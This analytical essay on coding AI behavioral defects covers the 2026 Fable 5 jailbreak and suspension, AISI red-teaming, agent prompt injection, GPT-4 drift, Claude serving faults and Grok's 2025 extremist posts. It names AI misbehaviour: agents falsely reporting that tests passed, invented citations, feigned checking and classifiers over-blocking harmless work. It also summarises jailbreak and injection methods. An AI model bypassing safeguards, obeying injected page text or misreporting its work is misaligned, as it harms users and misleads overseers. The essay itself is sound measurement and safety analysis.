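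Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., a source at Anthropic told Axios, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, which they did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred access for foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

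On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique.

### What outsiders confirm and dispute

Anthropic claims the technique gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic does not give its prompts or the number of attempts, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

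Moussouris supports the claim, writing in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says that Anthropic is not paying her. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper, so they could vouch for what rival models can do but not for what Amazon's researchers did.

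In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, government officials described a far more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Officials have published no evidence for this, and it conflicts with Moussouris's reading of the report. Accounts of Anthropic's response also conflict, which matters for judging the company but not for judging how Fable 5 behaves. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

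The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced the evidence most awkward for Anthropic. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on June 9 that his colleagues had extracted malicious answers to single questions within hours of getting access, and that after two more days they could sometimes make the model take several malicious steps with tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that opens a whole class of forbidden behavior. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but its view that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor is harder to reconcile with malicious use of tools.

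Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic is also the source for the statement that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

There is better outside evidence that the classifier blocks harmless requests. Anthropic concedes that it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining about this within days. The block rate alone can't show how many harmless requests are stopped. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 coding requests use the technique, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then stops 99 hostile requests and 999 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for each hostile one. Anthropic has not published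 the share of coding requests that use the technique or the share of harmless ones that the classifier flags.

Needless blocking happens in ordinary use and interferes with what the user wanted, so it could itself be a behavioral defect. But when a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Fable 5's limits on help with building AI models are covert, so they belong with other unannounced changes. The visible blocks probably cause no more than annoyance in most cases, but Moussouris argues that they slow down people who defend computer systems, which is a reason to record them as a candidate.

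### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past a classifier. Some requests are clearly benign, some clearly harmful, and some ambiguous because either a defender or an attacker might make them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably benign. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

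A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one. It might make the model point out a well-known flaw in an old program. A **narrow harmful** jailbreak gets the model to do one harmful thing, such as writing attacks on a single kind of flaw. A **universal** jailbreak lets the attacker expect an answer to almost any hacking request.

Anthropic considers Amazon's technique minor. Outsiders could not easily check this in June, because Anthropic decides where the margin ends. After the model returned, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should block. It classifies fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The patches in Amazon's report fit the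 "minor" label well, but the exploit demonstration fits it less well, even if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

On June 30 Anthropic also proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak. It was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They became a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in the later post.

| Criterion | What assessors ask | Low score | High score |
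|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many distinct tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill lie between the technique and a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
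| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no near-term repair is possible, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop at CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

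Amazon's technique would score high for discoverability because anyone can now read about it. Under the zero rule, it would still be rated CJS-0 if weaker models can do everything Fable 5 did. Otherwise, it could be rated several levels higher. The rating therefore depends on a comparison that only Anthropic has run in full, and Anthropic drafted the scale after its own dispute. The criterion is still sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, since a jailbreak that lets people do nothing more than a free scanner does is not an emergency.

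It is less useful for judging behavior, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and the model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this would be a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing. A count of behavioral defects needs a criterion that does not depend on what other tools can do.

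### Who supplied the trigger?

The trigger is the part of an input without which the behavior does not appear. Coders can separate jailbreaks from defects by asking two questions about it:

1. **Does the behavior appear without the trigger?** A tester replaces the suspicious part of the input with a plain version of the same request. If the behavior persists, the trick was unnecessary and the case goes on to the other tests.
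2. **If not, who supplied the trigger, and why?** If somebody designed it to get past a safeguard, the case is a jailbreak and does not count. If it was simply how a user worded an honest request, the case is ordinary use.

GPT-4o's flattery passes at the first question, since people met it by asking for an opinion.

The trigger in Amazon's case was three words long. The government considered it a jailbreak because the researchers had met a refusal and reworded their request until the model complied. Moussouris considered it "not a guardrail bypass" but a request that defenders make every day. Coders don't have to settle this, because the case is excluded under either reading. If it was a jailbreak, the rule excludes it. If it was ordinary use, the model fixed the code as the user asked, which breaches neither the user's evident interest nor Anthropic's published list. The exploit demonstration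 came from a test of the safeguards, and no public report describes it following an ordinary request.

### Does a weak safeguard break a promise?

One argument for coding the case as a defect is that a safeguard that is easy to bypass is defective, even if only malicious users try to bypass it. Fable 5's filters are part of its deployed configuration, and the working definition counts acts against a developer's stated standards. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", and it could offer such a capable model to the public only because of them. Amazon's researchers got past them within days by asking for something slightly different, so on this argument Anthropic broke a promise.

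Anthropic's promise was narrower than that. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying at launch that it expected adversaries to try to circumvent its measures. Anthropic says it also acknowledged in the launch post that existing safeguards are vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one. One minor bypass doesn't break a promise of strong but imperfect protection. But this can't be the whole answer, because a developer could then avoid having its problems counted by promising very little.

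A better reply is that if any bypass counted as a defect, the count would stop measuring behavior. The UK government notes in its summary of an AISI report that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass. All of them would therefore have a defect, and the totals would largely reflect how many skilled people had attacked each model. Counting only easily found bypasses would reduce this problem, but coders would need to know how long a typical attacker takes to find a bypass, and nobody has measured that for Fable 5.

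Still, the objection is right that a weak safeguard is a fault in the product. Coders should therefore keep a separate list of safeguard failures, quoting the developer's promise and recording the effort needed to bypass the safeguard and any known harm. Fable 5 belongs on that list. The Agent Incident Registry, which a later section examines, makes a related distinction by excluding jailbreaks that produce only text. If a bypass is so easy that people use it by accident, the trigger rule already treats those exchanges as ordinary use.

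### Two borderline inputs

Suppose the owner of a small online shop pastes in some code and types "fix this code". She has never heard of Amazon's report, and the classifier misses a request that it would normally block. Because she supplied the trigger in good faith, this is ordinary use, but the case still has to pass the other tests. If the model only repairs her code, nothing has gone wrong. If it also gives her an unrequested, working attack on her payment system, it acts against Anthropic's stated aim of blocking exploit generation. Coders should then check whether the behavior is repeatable and serious.

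The second input involves an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser. A user asks it to compare hotel prices. One of the pages contains a hidden instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger, and the agent follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user did nothing adversarial, but an attacker supplied the trigger, and the agent would have behaved well without it.

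Coders have good reasons to count this case, since reading strangers' web pages is part of the agent's job and the user plainly did not want to give away an address. But if they count every successful injection, the total will again depend on how hard attackers try. To find out whether the fault exists without an attacker, a tester can replace the hostile text with a harmless instruction in the same place, such as "mention the weather in your summary". If the agent obeys that too, the case is a defect, because the agent tends to follow instructions in whatever it reads and the attacker merely exploited that tendency. If the agent ignores plain instructions and obeys only elaborately disguised ones, the case is a safeguard failure.

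The law firm Burges Salmon describes a test in which CAISI attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining conventional software flaws with agent hijacking. In certain conditions, the attack could let someone control a session remotely and impersonate the user. It succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Because the attack depended partly on software flaws, it is not evidence that the agent obeys plain text on a page.

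| Case | Who supplied the trigger | Appears without it? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Nobody | Yes | Counted |
| Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | Researchers testing the safeguards | Patches yes; exploit code unknown | Not counted; safeguard failure |
| AISI's work on Fable 5 | Testers playing the attacker | Unknown | Not counted; safeguard failure |
| Shop owner gets repaired code | User, in good faith | Not applicable | No defect |
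| Agent obeys hostile and harmless page text alike | Author of the page | Yes | Counted if repeatable and serious |
| CAISI's hijack of ChatGPT Agent | Testers playing the attacker | Unknown | Not counted; safeguard failure |

### Why the size of the response is not evidence

The United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan. The suspension alone does not show that Fable 5 had done something unusually bad, because the reasons officials gave could also apply to a model that behaved perfectly. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told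 Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). An official told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set.

The scope of the suspension is an even poorer guide. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass involved Fable 5's safeguards. American users lost access because US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality quickly, it could have kept the models running for Americans, with no change in Fable 5's behavior.

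The end of the suspension doesn't establish the date of a repair either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that his letter also recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols and to report malicious activity, and that it reserved the department's right to reconsider. The new classifier may have influenced the decision, but so may Anthropic's commitments.

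Officials may know more than they have published. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. If such an attack were proven, coders would have an incident of misuse to record, but it would not change who supplied the trigger. The codebook should have separate fields for who acted in response, on what stated grounds, which users were affected and for how long. Coders should fill these in only after deciding whether the behavior counts, so that a dramatic response does not influence the decision.

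## GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025: lost ability, changed behavior or faulty servers

When users complain that a model has got worse, coders have to find out what changed. The model may have lost an ability, which would make the problem a capability gap and exclude it from the count. It may still have the ability but respond differently. Or the model may be unchanged but served by broken software, which the five tests do not yet cover. People confused these explanations during the waves of complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025.

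### The GPT-4 study of 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse since its release in March. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported results that seemed to confirm this. The researchers tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to developers, on the same mathematics questions, sensitive questions, programming exercises and visual puzzles.

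The mathematics test had 500 questions, such as whether 17077 is prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and wrote only "No".

For programming, the researchers gave GPT-4 fifty easy problems from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52 percent of the answers in March and 10 percent in June. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 21 percent to 5 percent, but it was not supposed to answer these directly, so the drop does not count as a lost ability.

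### A test with only one right answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0 percent. The two models are equally unskilled, because their answers don't depend on the number.

Suppose a model says "prime" with probability g whatever the number is, and a share s of the test numbers are prime. Then

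accuracy = s × g + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

If all the numbers are prime, s is 1 and the accuracy is g, so the test measures only how often the model says "prime". If half of them are prime, the accuracy is 50 percent for any g. The next table applies the formula to two guessers that say "prime" as often as the two versions of GPT-4 did. Its last row uses the natural share of primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 11 percent.

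| Share of primes in the test | Guesser that says "prime" 97.6% of the time (March) | Guesser that says "prime" 2.4% of the time (June) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11% | 13% | 87% |

With numbers picked at random from that range, the same two guessers would have produced headlines about a dramatic improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, checked the formula's assumption that the models were guessing. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

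They also explain why behavior can change while ability does not. A model acquires its abilities mainly in its first, very expensive stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an update. Instead, they regularly fine-tune the model, which is much cheaper and affects which abilities it displays. This is a good reason to expect stable abilities, but it isn't proof, because fine-tuning can suppress an ability so thoroughly that no user can recover it. The prime test can't show whether that happened, since GPT-4 never had any real skill at the task.

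Their criticism of the programming test is less accurate. They write that Chen and colleagues did not evaluate whether the code was correct, but LeetCode's judge accepted only programs that passed its tests. The flaw was that the judge also rejected correct programs if the answer contained anything else. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks meant for a chat window around its code, although the prompt asked for only the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a later version of their paper, the share of accepted answers was 52 percent for March and 70 percent for June. This difference of nine problems out of 50 is weak evidence that GPT-4 had improved, but it rules out the collapse that the first figures suggested.

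The study did find real changes in behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the June version's failure to reason step by step when asked. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, was also cautious about the popular reading of it. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

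In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, attributes the decline to three faults in its infrastructure. Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the large Opus. Customers can use them through Anthropic's service or two outside hosts, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

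| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 and fully rolled out by September 16 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Faulty selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; removed September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

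The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the problem much worse.

The other two faults affected the choice of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The second fault, an error in server settings, occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might include a few Thai characters or a program might contain an obvious mistake.

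The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Under some conditions, it returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

An earlier notice from Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), said that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4. That was a fair description of requests, but about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Heavy use explains much of the difference. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, someone who sends 50 unrelated requests has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.992^50)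 of encountering it at least once. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Coders should therefore record the share of requests and the share of users separately.

The three faults had little effect on the outside hosts. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not occur on either platform.

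Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In its postmortem, Anthropic is unusually specific and admits several failings, which makes the account more credible, but the figures come only from Anthropic. So does the assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which many users had suspected it of doing.

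### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in the spring of 2026. By April 14, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, was covering them, and nine days later the company published a comparable account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three separate causes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays that made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
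- On March 26, it released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. In later tests, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

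All three faults in 2025 were malfunctions in the systems that run the model. Of the three problems in 2026, only the deletion bug was a malfunction. The other two were changes that worked as Anthropic intended but turned out to be bad choices. Unlike the 2025 faults, the 2026 problems were in Claude Code and related products, and they did not affect customers who connected to the model directly. Anthropic has not published the share of users affected by any of the 2026 problems.

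Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a company account on X as saying that "the models themselves didn't regress". That is true of the weights, but Claude Code's users had a worse deployed configuration for several weeks. Willison (2026) accepts that the models were not to blame but still calls the problems material.

In both years, complaints were good evidence that something had changed, but not of what had changed. Investigating complaints doesn't always reveal a clear cause either. When OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints about its programming assistant, it found no single large fault and attributed them to a combination of shifts in behavior and smaller problems (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

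### The three-way rule

Coders can sort these cases into capability gaps, behavioral faults and service faults. A **service fault** occurs when software loses, misdirects or corrupts data on its way into, through or out of the model.

The serving software and the system prompt are both part of the deployed configuration, so the rule has to distinguish service faults from behavior. If the model followed an instruction, the result is behavior, even if somebody added the instruction by mistake. The brevity instruction of April 2026 therefore counts as behavior, and the deletion bug counts as a service fault.

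To tell the classes apart, a tester changes one thing at a time and sees whether performance returns.

1. **Change the host.** Run the same dated version on another company's servers, with the same prompts and settings. If performance returns, the first host has a service fault.
2. **Change the sampling.** Repeat the request many times, and also with the random element turned down. If the model often succeeds, it has the ability.
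3. **Change the prompt and the settings.** Reword the request, remove suspect instructions and raise the reasoning effort. If performance returns, the problem is behavior.

If nothing helps, the coder enters "capability gap" provisionally, since somebody may yet find a prompt that works.

Changing the host to check for a rare fault takes many requests. If the misrouting fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, a tester needs 373 requests for a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. Each request should start a new conversation, because follow-ups tend to go to the same server. Outsiders can't use this step for a model that only its developer hosts.

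Repeated sampling shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, and 2.8 percent of the answers differed. Between the March and June versions, 27 percent differed, far more than chance would explain. (A later section covers statistical tests for unannounced changes, which build on this idea.) On yes-or-no questions, however, occasional correct answers don't show that a model has an ability, because guessing also produces some correct answers.

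A higher score with a new prompt is evidence that the model already had the ability only if the prompt did not supply what the model lacked. @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*, a Japanese article on Anthropic's advice to developers, describes a customer-support test in which a better prompt raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88.9 to 98.9 percent. But the better prompt added rules for where to send each ticket, which the model may have had no way of knowing otherwise.

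Reasoning effort matters even more. The same article reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 30.9 percent on a set of very hard programming tasks at maximum effort, about 2.7 times its score at low effort. Whether the model appears able to do such a task depends on the effort setting, so coders should judge ability at the highest effort that users can select and keep the setting the same when they compare versions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* notes that Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Opus 5 at high, so a comparison at the default settings would change both the model and the effort.

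| Case | What restores performance | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on prime numbers, March and June 2023 | No prompt in either published test | Capability gap |
| June GPT-4 adds marks around its code | Removing the marks | Behavior; not serious |
| Claude's three faults, 2025 | Mostly a change of host; also repair of the software | Service fault |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Choosing a higher setting | Behavior; not serious |
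| Claude Code deletes earlier reasoning, 2026 | Repair of the software | Service fault |
| Brevity instruction in Claude Code, 2026 | Removing the instruction | Behavior; not serious |

The three "not serious" entries are judgments. A developer can remove the extra marks with a line of code, Anthropic told users about the lower effort setting and let them change it, and the brevity instruction lasted four days and had a small measured effect. Evidence of larger losses would change these codes.

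### Invented facts and false reports of success

Some failures combine a lack of ability with bad behavior. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a court decision that supports her case, and it gives the name and date of a decision that does not exist. Not knowing a suitable decision is a capability gap. Presenting an invented one as real may also be bad behavior, but only if the model could have recognized that it was guessing.

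A tester can check whether invented answers are a behavior or a capability gap by adding a sentence that allows the model to answer "I don't know", and then asking 50 questions that have an answer and 50 that do not. If the model now declines most of the unanswerable questions and still answers most of the others, it could tell them apart, and the inventions were behavior. If it invents answers as often as before, it probably can't recognize when it is guessing, which is a capability gap. If it declines everything, the added sentence has only made it more likely to decline. The test needs answerable questions because a model that always declines would otherwise get a perfect score, and the prime test needed composite numbers for the same reason.

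The same three categories apply to false reports of success. An agent asked to repair a login page may write that all the tests pass when it never ran them. Its failure to repair the page could be a capability gap. To classify the false report, a tester shows the agent the log of its own actions and asks which tests it ran. If it answers correctly, it could have reported honestly, so the false report is a behavioral problem. If it misreads a clear log, it lacks the ability to report accurately. If the software had deleted the log before the agent wrote its report, the cause is a service fault.

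The GPT-4 study contains an early example. In one answer that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduce, the March version listed the primes it would need to test as divisors of 19997 and said that none of them divided it, without showing any divisions. Its results on composite numbers suggest that it had not done the divisions silently either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is unclear where pretending to check ends and checking begins, though a list of remainders would have been good evidence of real work.

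Coders should therefore make two records for a mixed case, one for the failed task and one for what the model said about it. Only what the model said can be a behavioral defect. It will often be a serious one, because people rely on such statements when they file court papers and release software.

### Does the cause matter to users?

One objection to sorting failures by cause is that it serves developers and neglects the people who were harmed. A programmer who loses a day's work to a forgetful assistant is no better off for learning that a caching bug was responsible. Writing about GPT-4, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a change in behavior can break a customer's product as thoroughly as a lost ability would, and that it is "little comfort" to hear that the ability is still there under a different prompt.

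The objection is right for a count of incidents, but a count of defects concerns the model's own tendencies, and service faults are little evidence of those. Anthropic fixed the 2025 faults by correcting its software, without retraining Claude, and most customers who used Claude through outside hosts never encountered them. A tendency to flatter would have appeared on every host and might have persisted in the next version.

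If the count included service faults, they would also make up most of it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents from three months on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. About 74 percent produced a general server error, which a user sees as no answer. Only about five involved invalid output from a wrong configuration. Corrupted output that triggers no error may be more common than that, because it is harder to notice, but a total that included all 156 incidents would mostly measure how reliably a company keeps its servers running.

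The objection exposes a weakness in the rule. Because service faults don't count, a developer has a reason to blame its servers, and outsiders can rarely check. Coders should accept "service fault" only if an outsider has shown a difference between hosts, or if the developer has named the faulty component, the dates and the models affected. A mention of "infrastructure issues" alone is not enough, but Anthropic's two accounts meet the standard. Without such evidence, coders should record the cause as "unknown" and count the case as behavior if it passes the five tests, flagging it so that readers can exclude it.

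Accepted service faults, like safeguard failures, go on a separate list, with their duration and the shares of requests and users they affected. The list would show that the misrouting fault lasted from August 5 to September 16, 2025, on Anthropic's own service, and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and about 30 percent of Claude Code users at least once.

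## Grok in May and July 2025: choosing the unit to count

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved in public twice within eight weeks in 2025. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Adolf Hitler. Both episodes occurred on the social network X, where Grok replies publicly to users who tag its account, @grok. Depending on the unit, the count for these two episodes is one, two, three or more, or a number that nobody outside xAI can work out.

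### The May remarks and the July posts

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, someone on X asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that Grok answered by explaining white genocide and a disputed anti-apartheid song. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Late on Thursday, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts and that xAI had reversed it.

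On Tuesday, July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its July 12 apology, xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" (quoted in afaqs!, 2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* puts the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. KION reported xAI's statement that the update was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. That fits the report in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that Grok seemed to stop giving public text answers on Tuesday afternoon.

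The update had brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt. xAI ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see whether the behavior goes away) to find the harmful ones. Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI identified: to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human".

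Both episodes pass the five tests. Grok was on general release, and in May it brought up South African politics with users who had asked about baseball. The July posts contradicted xAI's stated aim of truthful and helpful answers, and some attacked people with Jewish surnames, which is a more serious harm than annoyance. Musk suggested that users were partly responsible, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated", as CBS News reported. Some users probably did provoke it once word got around. But according to xAI's later account, Grok picked up extremist views from posts it read as part of its normal operation.

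The July case counts as behavior because the software delivered the instructions intact and Grok followed them, although the phrase "code path" could suggest a service fault.

### Were the weights innocent?

xAI said that the July cause was independent of the underlying language model. The claim affects the coding, because if it is wrong, the fault may still be in the weights.

For May, the circumstantial evidence supports xAI's account. The remarks concerned one narrow subject, appeared in answers to unrelated questions, and started and stopped within a day. An added instruction explains this easily, and retraining a model that quickly would be unusual. Grok's reply to Fortune (2025) that it was following an instruction from its creators is weak support, because a chatbot can repeat what is in its prompt but can also make up a plausible reason for something it has just done.

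The July claim is harder to accept in full, because the prompt may have been necessary for the behavior but not sufficient. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. An instruction to match the tone of a post produces Nazi replies only if the model goes along with a Nazi post, and that tendency could come from training. Musk's description of Grok as over-compliant supports this explanation.

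A tester could separate the two explanations by running Grok's model and another developer's model on the same set of posts, each with and without the three lines. If both models produce extremist text with the lines and neither does without them, the prompt is enough to explain the episode. If only Grok's model does, the prompt and the weights both contributed. xAI's ablations cover at most the two Grok runs, and the company identified the lines responsible without giving rates for either condition. It also hadn't published system cards, which describe a model's training and test results, when The Decoder looked at Grok 4 later in July, so outsiders had no official baseline for how readily Grok produced hateful text before the update.

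The onset date is also uncertain. NPR traced the behavior to an update over the weekend, and Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok on Friday, July 4. Both dates are earlier than Monday night. The OECD's incident monitor dates its record, *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), to July 6, but the articles in that record run to at least July 9, so the date may refer to an early complaint about political bias. Coders should enter July 7 as the onset, citing xAI, and note that it may have been earlier.

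### Five units and their totals

The table counts the two episodes in each unit, with two readings of "event".

| Unit | May | July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, if each offending post is one | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Event, if each unbroken episode is one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Version | Probably Grok 3 | Probably Grok 3 | Probably 1 |
| Checkpoint | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; at least 1 |
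| Product | Grok's replies on X | Grok's replies on X | 1 |

Public information can't fill the cells marked "unknown". Outsiders can't recover the number of posts because of deletions. The model was probably Grok 3 in both months, since Wikipedia's *Grok (chatbot)* gives July 9 as the release date of Grok 4, a day after the worst posts. The checkpoint under that name could have changed several times between May and July, or not at all.

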